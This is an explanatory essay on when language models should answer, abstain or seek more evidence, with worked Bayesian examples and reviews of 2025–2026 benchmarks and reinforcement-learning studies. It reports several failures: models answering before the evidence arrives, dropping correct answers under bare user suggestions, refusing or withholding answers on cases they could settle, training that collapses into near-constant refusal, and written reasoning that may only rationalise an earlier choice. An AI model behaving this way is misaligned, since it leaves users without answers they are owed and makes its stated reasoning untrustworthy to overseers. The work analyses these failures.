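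$$P(\text{city}\mid\text{clue}) = \frac{P(\text{city})\,P(\text{clue}\mid\text{city})}{\sum_{c} P(c)\,P(\text{clue}\mid c)}$$

| Candidate | Before | Chance of the clue | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.270 | 0.78 |
| Porto | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
| Valparaíso | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| Something else | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.345 | 1.00 |

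Lisbon's probability now passes the commitment threshold of 0.75 for an error penalty of *L* = 3, but not the 0.90 threshold for *L* = 9. Valparaíso overtakes Porto even though its probability falls slightly, because the clue counts much more heavily against Porto.

The odds that Lisbon is right are 0.270 to 0.075, or 3.6 to 1. Committing beats abstaining when the odds are above *L* to 1. To reach 9 to 1, the model needs a further clue that is 2.5 times as likely if the city is Lisbon as if it isn't.

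The multiplication works only if each clue adds something new. If a friend from the same tour also remembers the earthquake, applying the clue a second time would raise Lisbon's probability to 0.92 without new evidence. The 10% for "something else" is an average over many cities, and one of them may fit the clue very well, so after each clue a model should look for new candidates as well as reweigh the old ones.

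### When another clue is worth its cost

A clue is worth asking for only if it could change what the model does. Before the traveller mentions the guide, the model would abstain at *L* = 3 and earn 0. If it asks about the guide, there is a 34.5% chance of hearing about an earthquake, and naming Lisbon then earns 0.13 points on average. Otherwise Porto leads with a probability of only 0.34, and the model still abstains. The question is therefore worth 0.345 × 0.13, or about 0.045 points.

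The earlier question of whether the city is a national capital separates the three named candidates much better. If capitals account for a quarter of the probability assigned to "something else", a "yes" raises the probability of Lisbon to 0.90. The table shows how many points each question adds to the average score.

| Error penalty *L* | Asking about the guide | Asking about the capital |
|---|---|---|
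| 0 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

At *L* = 9, asking either question alone is worth nothing, because no single answer raises the probability of Lisbon above 0.90. Asking both is worth 0.225 points, since two favourable answers raise it to 0.98. A model that looks only one question ahead would therefore give up too soon.

A model that has passed the commitment threshold may still do better by asking another question, because passing it only means that committing now beats abstaining for good. After the earthquake clue, naming Lisbon at *L* = 3 earns 0.13 points on average, but asking about the capital first raises this to 0.74. The model should ask unless the penalty for asking is more than 0.61 points.

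The classical stopping rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses. Each observation has a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other, and the test multiplies these ratios together as the observations come in. Testing continues while the product Λ stays between two boundaries:

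$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} \;<\; \Lambda \;<\; \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

Suppose that only Lisbon and Porto are possible, and that we can ask several friends who took separate tours of the same city whether their guide mentioned an earthquake. The tolerated chance of choosing Lisbon when Porto is correct is α, and the tolerated chance of the opposite error is β. Each yes multiplies Λ by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each no multiplies it by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are about 0.053 and 19. If the first two answers are yes, we choose Lisbon, and if the first four are no, we choose Porto. After one of each, Λ is about 2.7, which is between the boundaries, so we ask another friend. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

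Wald's test uses one source of evidence and determines only when to stop. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) extends this to buying answers from several language models that differ in price, speed and accuracy, so the rule must also determine which model to query next. For repeated samples from a single model, *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) proves that the expected number of samples grows in proportion to log(1/δ), where δ is the tolerated chance of error. Cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% therefore only about doubles the number of samples, though an answer the model gives consistently may still be false.

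### Whether models wait for the facts

Doctors usually learn about a case in stages, so diagnosis is a natural way to test whether models wait for more evidence before answering. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut 1,035 written exam cases into short pieces, such as the patient's age, symptoms or blood tests, and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. Cases in the benchmark, called MINT, average about nine turns.

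In the question-first design, the model sees the question and answer options before any facts about the patient. It is instructed to wait until it has enough information. After each piece of information, it can wait, answer, or change an earlier answer. In the question-last design, the model gets the same information in the same order but sees the question and options only at the end.

Many first answers came early. GPT-5-mini gave over 55% of its first answers within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a model with extra medical training, answered in 99.9% of cases before it had received any facts about the patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 3.7%. The table shows accuracy on the 600 MedQA cases, excluding those without an answer, which have their own column.

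| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question first: no final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 0.2% | 86.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3% | 73.1% | 76.4% | 50.3% | 75.6% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |

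A model gives its first answer after seeing only part of the case and its question-last answer after seeing all of it, so even a perfect reasoner would show a gap between the two. Fang and colleagues emphasise this gap, which averages about 20 percentage points. The largest gap, 62.6 points on a set of skin cases, was for Med42-70B, which was guessing from the options alone.

A fairer comparison uses the final answers, given after both designs have revealed the whole case. Asking the question early barely lowered GPT-5-mini's final accuracy, because the model corrected most of its early mistakes. Med42-70B ended 11 points lower when the question came first, and the small Qwen2.5-3B fell from 50.2% to 29.8%. Some weaker models seem to keep their early answers. Stronger models' early answers do harm mainly if someone acts on them before the case is complete.

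The question-first design also made some models too cautious. Even after seeing the complete case, Claude never gave a final answer in about a fifth of cases, and MedGemma-27B never did in half. Claude gave a correct final answer in about 73% of all cases with the question first and about 90% with the question last. The general instructions cover when to wait but don't identify the last piece of the case, which may explain some of this caution.

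When models changed their answers, the stronger ones usually improved them. GPT-5-mini went from wrong to right in 20.0% of the MedQA cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%. Across commercial models, Fang and colleagues report a ratio of improvements to new errors of up to 10.6 to 1. Qwen2.5-3B spoiled more of its answers (16.0%) than it fixed (9.6%). Fang and colleagues call the improvements "self-correction", which gives too much credit, because the models received new facts between answers. Much of the improvement is ordinary updating, like the change that moved Valparaíso above Porto.

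### Laboratory results as a trigger

Fang and colleagues also split 249 of the cases into ten turns each and varied the turn at which the laboratory results appeared. When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave 75.0% of its first answers at that turn. It first answered at the turn the results came in only 13.9% of cases when that was turn 5, and 8.3% when it was turn 10. For diseases that doctors identify mainly from laboratory tests, the figure at turn 2 was 88.0%, compared with 45.5% for other diseases.

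The results clearly affect when the model answers but have little effect on its accuracy. GPT-5-mini's first answers were 76.8% correct with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle, and 77.1% with late results. Claude did slightly worse with late results than with early ones.

This weakens the recommendation to hold laboratory results back, which Fang and colleagues say prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. That figure is the gap between Claude's first answers when the question came first (69.1%) and its answers when the question came last (92.4%). The laboratory results came late in both cases, so the gap measures the effect of the question's timing. With the question last, GPT-5-mini scored about 96% wherever the results were placed. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence can't affect the final probabilities, but it does affect when a candidate first crosses the threshold.

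The facts and their order are the same in both designs, so comparing them shows the combined effect of knowing the question early and being allowed to answer at any time, but not the effect of each. Seeing the question early might help a model notice relevant facts, while being allowed to answer early might lead it to guess. Models also weren't penalized for answering early, and "change" was an official option, so some first answers may have been tentative guesses rather than commitments. Fang and colleagues describe the question-last design as a tool for analysis, not a realistic way to use a model, since a patient's question usually comes first. The cases are also multiple-choice exam questions, in which the model receives the facts without having to ask for them.

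*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) found a similar rush among models that interpret images as well as text. When researchers supplied the evidence in parts, 62% of first answers came in the first two fifths of the conversation. Accuracy in successive fifths was 39%, 46%, 46%, 47% and 40%. The final drop doesn't prove that waiting too long is harmful, because the questions still open by then may have been the hardest. The instructions also required either an answer or a clarifying question at every turn. The paper proposes giving models an explicit way to indicate that the evidence is not yet sufficient. However, MINT's models had a "wait" option and many still answered early. Handler and colleagues' safety prompt also only partly prevented unjustified answers.

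### Whether models ask for the right facts

Outside an exam, a model often has to request the missing evidence itself. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built problems in which the smallest set of facts that settles the answer is known. In one example, a swimming animal may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three facts distinguish all four: whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. If the model asks about them in that order, it needs one question to identify the shark but all three to identify the penguin. It therefore can't fix the number of questions in advance and has to judge after each answer whether to stop.

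Models almost always noticed that something was missing, calling an incomplete logic problem complete only 0.6% of the time. They were much worse at judging how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model named the exact set of missing facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or 20% when three were. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. The same models solved the logic problems once they had the facts, so their weakness was in asking for them.

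A poor first question did little damage if the model kept asking questions. When the first question turned up no needed fact but the second did, 12 of 14 models still ended with enough evidence almost as often as when the first question succeeded, within 5 percentage points. Asking questions one at a time tended to work better than asking the same number in a batch, probably because each answer can guide the next question. The exception was a set of easy mathematics problems, where models limited to one question per turn often stopped early and guessed.

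In the game of Twenty Questions, models quickly eliminated most of the possibilities but then struggled to separate the last few. The same difficulty arises in the city puzzle, where most clues that fit Lisbon also fit Porto. Good questions weren't enough, since different models that read the same completed dialogue often reached different answers. Huang and colleagues assign every question the same cost, so their results don't show whether a model would choose a cheap blood test over a slightly more informative biopsy.

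### Quiz bowl and the cost of waiting

Waiting carries no penalty in MINT, but in quiz bowl, a team competition, it can lose the question. A moderator reads a series of clues that go from obscure to easy, and a player can buzz in to answer at any point. A correct answer typically earns 10 points and an early wrong one loses 5, so *L* = 0.5 and the threshold is one in three. Opponents complicate this because they may answer first if a team waits, but if the team answers wrong, they can hear the rest of the question without competition.

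Jordan Boyd-Graber, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has staged quiz-bowl contests between people and computers since 2012, according to Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*. His system, QANTA, has beaten the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings but lost one match 190–160 to four other *Jeopardy!* winners. One of them, Roger Craig, told the university magazine in *Can AI and People Play Nice* that QANTA sometimes made mistakes on clues requiring lateral thinking.

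*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) uses the format to test calibration. Writers produced 243 questions with an editing tool that showed GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence. They revised the clues so that the model stayed wrong until near the end, while people could still work out the answer. The researchers then held 93 matches among 17 teams of experienced players and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B.

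Their measure of calibration error, CalScore, gives extra weight to what a model believes before people know the answer:

$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\Big(\mathbb{E}_t\big[(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t\big]\Big)$$

Here *c*<sub>t</sub> is the model's confidence after clue *t*, and *g*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. The term *h*<sub>t</sub> is the share of human buzzes up to that clue that were correct. The formula averages over the clues, and *r* rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. A wrong guess with confidence 0.80 contributes −0.80 if no human has yet buzzed correctly. A correct guess with confidence 0.90 contributes only 0.18 if *h*<sub>t</sub> is 0.8.

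CalScore is a flawed measure of calibration because a guess's expected contribution rises with the stated confidence whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong. A model that is 60% sure therefore scores better by stating 100%, which the Brier and log scores would discourage. The human term *h*<sub>t</sub> is also sensitive to small numbers of buzzes, since one correct buzz with no wrong ones sets it to 1, even if most teams are still listening.

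With stated confidence, GPT-4 scored 0.588, GPT-4o 0.604 and Mistral 0.881. The buzzes are more informative than these scores. The best quarter of human teams buzzed correctly at more than twice the best model's rate. Most other human players knew less than GPT-4 and GPT-4o for most of the question, yet had a better balance of correct to incorrect buzzes. When their current guess was right, people usually buzzed more than half the time, while the models did so less than 45% of the time. The models therefore buzzed too often with wrong answers and too rarely with right ones. In a question about the novelist Alice Walker, one clue described her trip to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players recognised Walker.

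Part of the gap comes from the design, since the writers looked for clues that drew confident wrong guesses from a related model. The researchers also set each model's buzzing threshold using older, easier questions, so some of the reckless buzzing may reflect a badly chosen threshold. Even so, GPT-4o won all four of its games at the tournament's MIT site, according to QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*. The penalty for a wrong answer is only half the reward for a right one, so a player can give many wrong answers and still win.

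*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 quiz tournament in which people and AI systems played on the same teams. 20.0% of human buzzes were wrong, compared with 29.4% of buzzes by the AI systems, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Teams could mute an AI teammate, and eight of the nine gained points by doing so, though usually later than would have been best. When people and AI systems disagreed on the untimed bonus questions, choosing an answer by the systems' stated confidence worked little better than chance. The organisers planned another tournament, *QANTA 2026*, for June 2026, with images as some of the clues.

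### Giving up an answer under suggestion

In a conversation, a model also has to handle suggestions that contain no evidence. If the traveller asks "Could it be Genoa?" without giving a reason, the clues haven't changed. At most, the model should list Genoa separately instead of including it in "something else".

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on such suggestions. The model first chooses between two answers to a medical question. At each later turn, it sees one new option and must either keep its answer or switch. In one version, the first two options include the correct answer and every later suggestion is wrong. In another, the correct answer is missing, so the model should choose "None of the above" and keep it. A single wrong switch counts as failure, so a model that gives way 10% of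 the time at each turn keeps only 73% of its answers after three turns.

In a separate two-turn test, the researchers took cases where the model had chosen "None of the above" and then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows the results on MedQA.

| Model | Correct with all options at once | Keeps the correct answer | Keeps "None of the above" | Accepts a wrong suggestion | Accepts the correct suggestion |
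|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 69.5% | 4.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 15.4% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 49.2% | 47.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 57.4% | 41.0% | 25.0% | 36.3% | 65.7% |

Most models were less likely to keep an abstention than a correct answer. GPT-5.2 kept almost all of its correct answers, but it kept "None of the above" to the end on only about 70% of MedQA questions and 49% of those in the other two sets. Guo and colleagues report drops of 21 to 35 percentage points, but they compare these figures with accuracy when the correct answer is available, which isn't the right baseline for abstaining.

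Most of GPT-5.2's failures on MedQA probably came at the first choice, when it picked a wrong option over "None of the above". If the model gave way to suggestion 4.2% of the time at each of three later turns, it would still keep 88% of its abstentions, so suggestion may not be the main cause.

Guo and colleagues use the term "blind switching" for accepting right and wrong suggestions equally often. This describes the three larger Qwen3 models, but not the other large models, which accepted correct suggestions much more often than wrong ones. The Qwen3 models may have been answering at random because they couldn't handle the format, rather than giving way to the user. They kept an answer 6% of the time, about the chance of four coin tosses all landing heads, and 13% of the time on the other two sets, about the chance for three tosses. These models also pull down the averages.

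### Whether the choice comes before the written reasoning

If a model settles on an answer, such as Lisbon, before it writes anything, asking for a ranked list may not make it consider alternatives. Several 2026 studies looked inside models for the point at which they choose an answer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, used short yes/no problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. Qwen3-4B had to write a few lines before its verdict. At each point, they computed how strongly the model would favour "yes" over "no" if it had to finish with a verdict:

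$$\delta = \ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

They counted the preference as settled from the point where it favoured the eventual verdict with δ at least 2 in size (a probability of about 0.88) and never flipped again. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. The preference also settled early on wrong answers, so the measure tracks what the model will answer rather than whether the answer is correct. An early preference does not show that the model wrote the remaining text only for appearance. When adding four numbers, it may simply have finished the arithmetic a line or two earlier. Researchers can identify when the preference settled only afterwards, once they know that no later flip occurred.

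How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on how hard the task is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of two large reasoning models from their internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed them. This was clearest on easy questions that mainly required recall, while on hard science questions the models showed genuine reasoning. Stopping once the internal answer was clear cut the text by up to 80% on the easier set and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

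Other work suggests that an answer obtained before a model finishes reasoning may not be its decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) followed Boppana and colleagues' method as closely as possible on a much smaller model and did not find the early signal. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it later rejected, the readout identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time, so it was mostly detecting what the model was about to write. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) interrupted models during their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. A model could often answer correctly from the prompt alone but then fail when interrupted partway through, and its answers became reliably correct only near the end.

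Models can also decide early whether to act or seek more evidence. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation. When the models did not write out their reasoning, their internal activity predicted the decision almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When they did, the AUROC before the reasoning was 0.664, barely above the 0.631 from the text alone, and it rose sharply only at the end. By contrast, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict whether a model would use a tool, such as a search engine, before or very early in its reasoning. Altering the internal activity flipped 7% to 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

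A ranked list could be a justification of the same kind. A model that already favours Lisbon might write 0.45 beside it and then fill in plausible figures for the rest. But the list also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words, so an entry such as Porto at 0.25 could influence the model's next question. None of these experiments had models keep a ranked list while evidence arrived, so they don't show which of the two happens.

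The earthquake clue can test whether a model updates all its candidates. If it does, Valparaíso should move above Porto. A model that only raises Lisbon's probability may leave the others in their old order. Another test is to swap the probabilities for Lisbon and Porto in the model's list before asking for its final answer. If the answer is still Lisbon, the list probably only recorded a choice the model had already made. The list could still help the user if its probabilities are calibrated.

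### A procedure for evidence that comes in stages

Nobody has tested the following four steps together, but each addresses a failure in the experiments above.

1. **Delay the question.** If the evidence will arrive anyway, software can collect it first and then send the model all of it with the question, much as accident investigators publish facts before naming a cause. If the model has to choose what to ask, it needs the question from the start. In that case, the prompt should offer "not yet" as an output and announce when the evidence is complete, so that the model doesn't wait for ever.

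2. **Keep the list.** After each clue, the model should estimate how likely that clue is under every candidate, including "something else", and software can do the multiplication. This makes the reason for each change visible. A user's bare suggestion can add a candidate to the list, but it shouldn't raise the total probability of the cities it came from.

3. **Request the most discriminating evidence.** The model can propose several questions and estimate the chance of each reply under each candidate. Software can then calculate which question adds most to the expected score after its cost. Near the end, this usually means a question that separates the top two candidates, which is where models in Twenty Questions struggled. If no single question is worth its cost, it is worth checking pairs before giving up.

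4. **Recheck before committing.** A new session can read all the evidence in a different order, without seeing the earlier answer or the user's suggestions. Since order shouldn't matter, a different answer is a sign that the evidence hasn't settled the question, or that the model hasn't used it properly. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the same model can repeat the same mistake. If the two readings agree and the calibrated probability is above the threshold, the model can commit. If they don't, and there is no time to ask anything else, it should answer "unknown" and attach the latest list.

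## Training a model to withhold an answer until the evidence supports it

Instructions and filters don't change the model itself. Developers can also train a model to abstain, usually with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. What the model learns about abstaining depends on the reward for answering "unknown".

### Why a reward for correctness alone teaches guessing

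The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Here *L* = 0, so any guess with a chance of being right earns more on average than "unknown".

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, makes responses more likely if they score above their group's average and less likely if they score below it. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and any other response scores 0, and a model answers the city puzzle four times, with one right answer, two wrong ones and one "unknown". The average is 0.25, so training penalises "unknown" as much as each wrong answer. If no answer is right, all four responses score 0 and nothing changes. Training with these scores can therefore make "unknown" less likely but never more likely.

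### A separate score for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use a three-way reward instead:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{correct} \\ 0 & \text{abstain} \\ -1 & \text{wrong} \end{cases}$$

The same four responses now average −0.25, and "unknown" scores above that average. This happens whenever a group has more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the commitment threshold of 0.50 for an error penalty of *L* = 1.

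The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. They also tried deducting or awarding half a point for abstaining.

| Reward used in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Correct or not | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way, abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
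| Three-way, abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-way, abstaining earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model trained with the standard three-way reward gave 3.7 fewer correct answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the model trained with the correct-or-not reward. That is worthwhile if *L* is above about 0.18. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the other model was wrong almost every time.

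The reward also fixes the penalty in advance. At *L* = 3, the standard version would score −1.6 points per 100 questions, slightly worse than never answering. Awarding 0.5 for abstaining moves the threshold to 0.75, the threshold for *L* = 3, and that version would score 3.1 points. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they compared the versions at *L* = 1, the penalty that a reward of 0 implies.

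Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, is a simpler way to teach abstention but can generalise badly. In one comparison, the researchers sampled 256 responses to each training question and replaced the target answer with "I don't know" if none was right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The original model had solved 83.0%, and the model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6%.

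### A score for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and state its confidence. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. An answer with a confidence of 0.90 scores 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong.

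Training on the Brier score alone would make the model worse, because the easiest way to be perfectly calibrated is to give an absurd answer with zero confidence. The table shows the average reward for three possible answers to the city puzzle, each with a confidence that matches its chance of being correct.

| Answer | Confidence | Correctness and Brier score | Brier score only | Correctness and log score |
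|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| Porto | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| An invented city | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the combined reward, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so the most probable answer is always best. The log score doesn't guarantee this, because its penalties are unbounded. With equal weights, the invented city would earn more on average than any answer less than about 65% likely to be right.

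The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked the evidence. They also tested a checker, a second copy of the model trained to predict whether an answer was right. The last two columns show averages across six other sets of questions.

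| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a checker | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only on correctness had an AUROC of 0.50, so its stated confidence was useless for deciding which answers to withhold. The combined reward fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. However, an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. After training on mathematics, the separate checker also sorted right from wrong answers better than the model trained with the combined reward did (0.78 against 0.67).

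The reward affected calibration more than the prompt did. A model rewarded only for correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 when prompted to reason about its uncertainty, down from 0.37. The training also improves confidence estimates for ranked lists. When the trained model gave several competing answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidence in them added up to about 1, as it should, but on other questions the total was often above 1.

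### A threshold in the prompt

A user might prefer a model that adjusts to any threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one on mathematics problems. They put a random threshold *t* in each prompt and set the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*), which equals −*L*, for an error.

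This failed. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at *t* = 0, where wrong guesses carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noisy signal from so many different penalties.

They then had the model state a confidence *c*, with software answering whenever *c* was at least *t*. To get a single reward, they rescaled the points to 1 for a correct answer, 2*t* − 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error, and averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

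$$\int_0^c (2y-1)\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt \;=\; 2cy - c^2 \;=\; y-(c-y)^2$$

Damani and colleagues used this same reward. Rewarding calibrated confidence is therefore equivalent to training for every threshold at once, without the model having to apply any of them.

With this reward, the small model Qwen3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.90 on 100 very hard mathematics problems, compared with 0.79 after ordinary training and 0.71 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved more of the problems (68% against 40%). The skill transferred only partly to SimpleQA's short factual questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 but the calibration error was still 0.46. The researchers describe this as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is still poor calibration. Qwen3-4B could answer only 6% of the questions correctly, yet on at least 40% of them it gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.5 or higher.

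### Collapse into constant refusal

A penalty for errors can also train a model to stop answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on half its questions and a 10% chance on the other half, and the penalty for an error, *L*, is 3. Answering everything scores −0.90 points per question, answering only the easy half scores 0.40, and never answering scores 0. Training should lead the model to answer only the easy half, but it can get stuck never answering.

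The cause is that the model's inclination to answer, *v*, is partly shared between questions. Training changes *v* in proportion to

$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

where *P* is the probability that the model answers and *m* is the average score for answering. The hard questions make *m* negative overall, so *v* falls for the easy questions too. The term β(*v* − *v*<sub>0</sub>) comes from a penalty that developers add to keep the model close to its original behaviour, and it should pull *v* back towards its starting value, *v*<sub>0</sub>. But the factor *P*(1 − *P*) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and only 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the pull towards its old behaviour has much effect.

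In this example, the average reward would meanwhile rise from −0.90 to 0, so a developer watching the training curve would see steady improvement.

Che and colleagues demonstrated the collapse by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions that were not in the training set, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7B model collapsed just as fast, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, and then began answering again. The researchers designed the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, so the experiment shows that collapse can happen but not how common it is.

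GRPO can also override the penalty the developer chose, because it usually divides the scores by their spread within the group. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth answers. After this division, the eighth response scores +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Once answers become this rare, the model trains as if *L* were 1, and its threshold moves to 0.50.

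*TruthRL* avoided collapse in its main experiments, probably for two reasons. It uses *L* = 1, so dividing by the spread doesn't change the threshold. Its model also began with more right answers than wrong ones, so answering everything didn't lose points. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule-based grader instead of a language model, the trained model collapsed. It gave wrong answers to 3.6% of questions, right answers to almost none, and abstained on the rest. A strict grader can reject correct answers because of their wording, which makes answering score worse on average than abstaining.

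Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question in training, rewarding it for correctness and calibrated confidence, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use. They give correctness twice the weight of the Brier score. With equal weights, a model that is almost always wrong gains little reward by improving, because *p*² is nearly flat close to zero. On the mixture that had caused the collapse, their method raised the small model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the test doesn't show whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

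### Training the model or training a checker

If software will apply the threshold anyway, a developer could leave the answering model unchanged and train only the part that judges its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* Their reward is 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for an error and 0 for abstaining, which gives the same threshold as before.

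The first approach used four versions of reinforcement learning, which differed in how many responses the method compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the penalty changed with the threshold. The second approach used a checker trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict whether each was right. The baseline was the original model's probability that its own answer was true, after logistic recalibration.

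The evaluation used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in training. TriviaQA and NQ-Open are collections of short factual questions, but all training and calibration used TriviaQA. Scores are in points per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
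| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Recalibrated confidence | 2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained checker | 4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the checker raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut average selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%, but its effect depended on the threshold. At 0.65, the checker and the recalibrated confidence both released answers to about 40% of the questions, and the checker reduced selective risk from 23.0% to 16.2%. At 0.85, the recalibrated confidence released only 2 of 2,000 answers, while the checker released 20.9% of its answers with a selective risk of 11.3%. Fitting the logistic curve to the same 8,000 answers made no difference,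 so the gain came from what the checker learned from the questions and answers themselves, not simply from more data.

All four versions of reinforcement learning scored far better than the untrained model with a threshold in its prompt, but none beat recalibrated confidence on average. None of the changes between versions reliably improved the score. For example, making the penalty follow the threshold raised the score in two of three repetitions and lowered it in the third. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about 2 percentage points, so the stated threshold hardly affected this model either.

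According to Terven and colleagues, one likely difficulty is that the model learns about the penalty only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. If every response in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the scores equally, and comparing them within the group cancels the change. Their training runs were also short, at 504 questions each, so the results don't rule out success with longer training.

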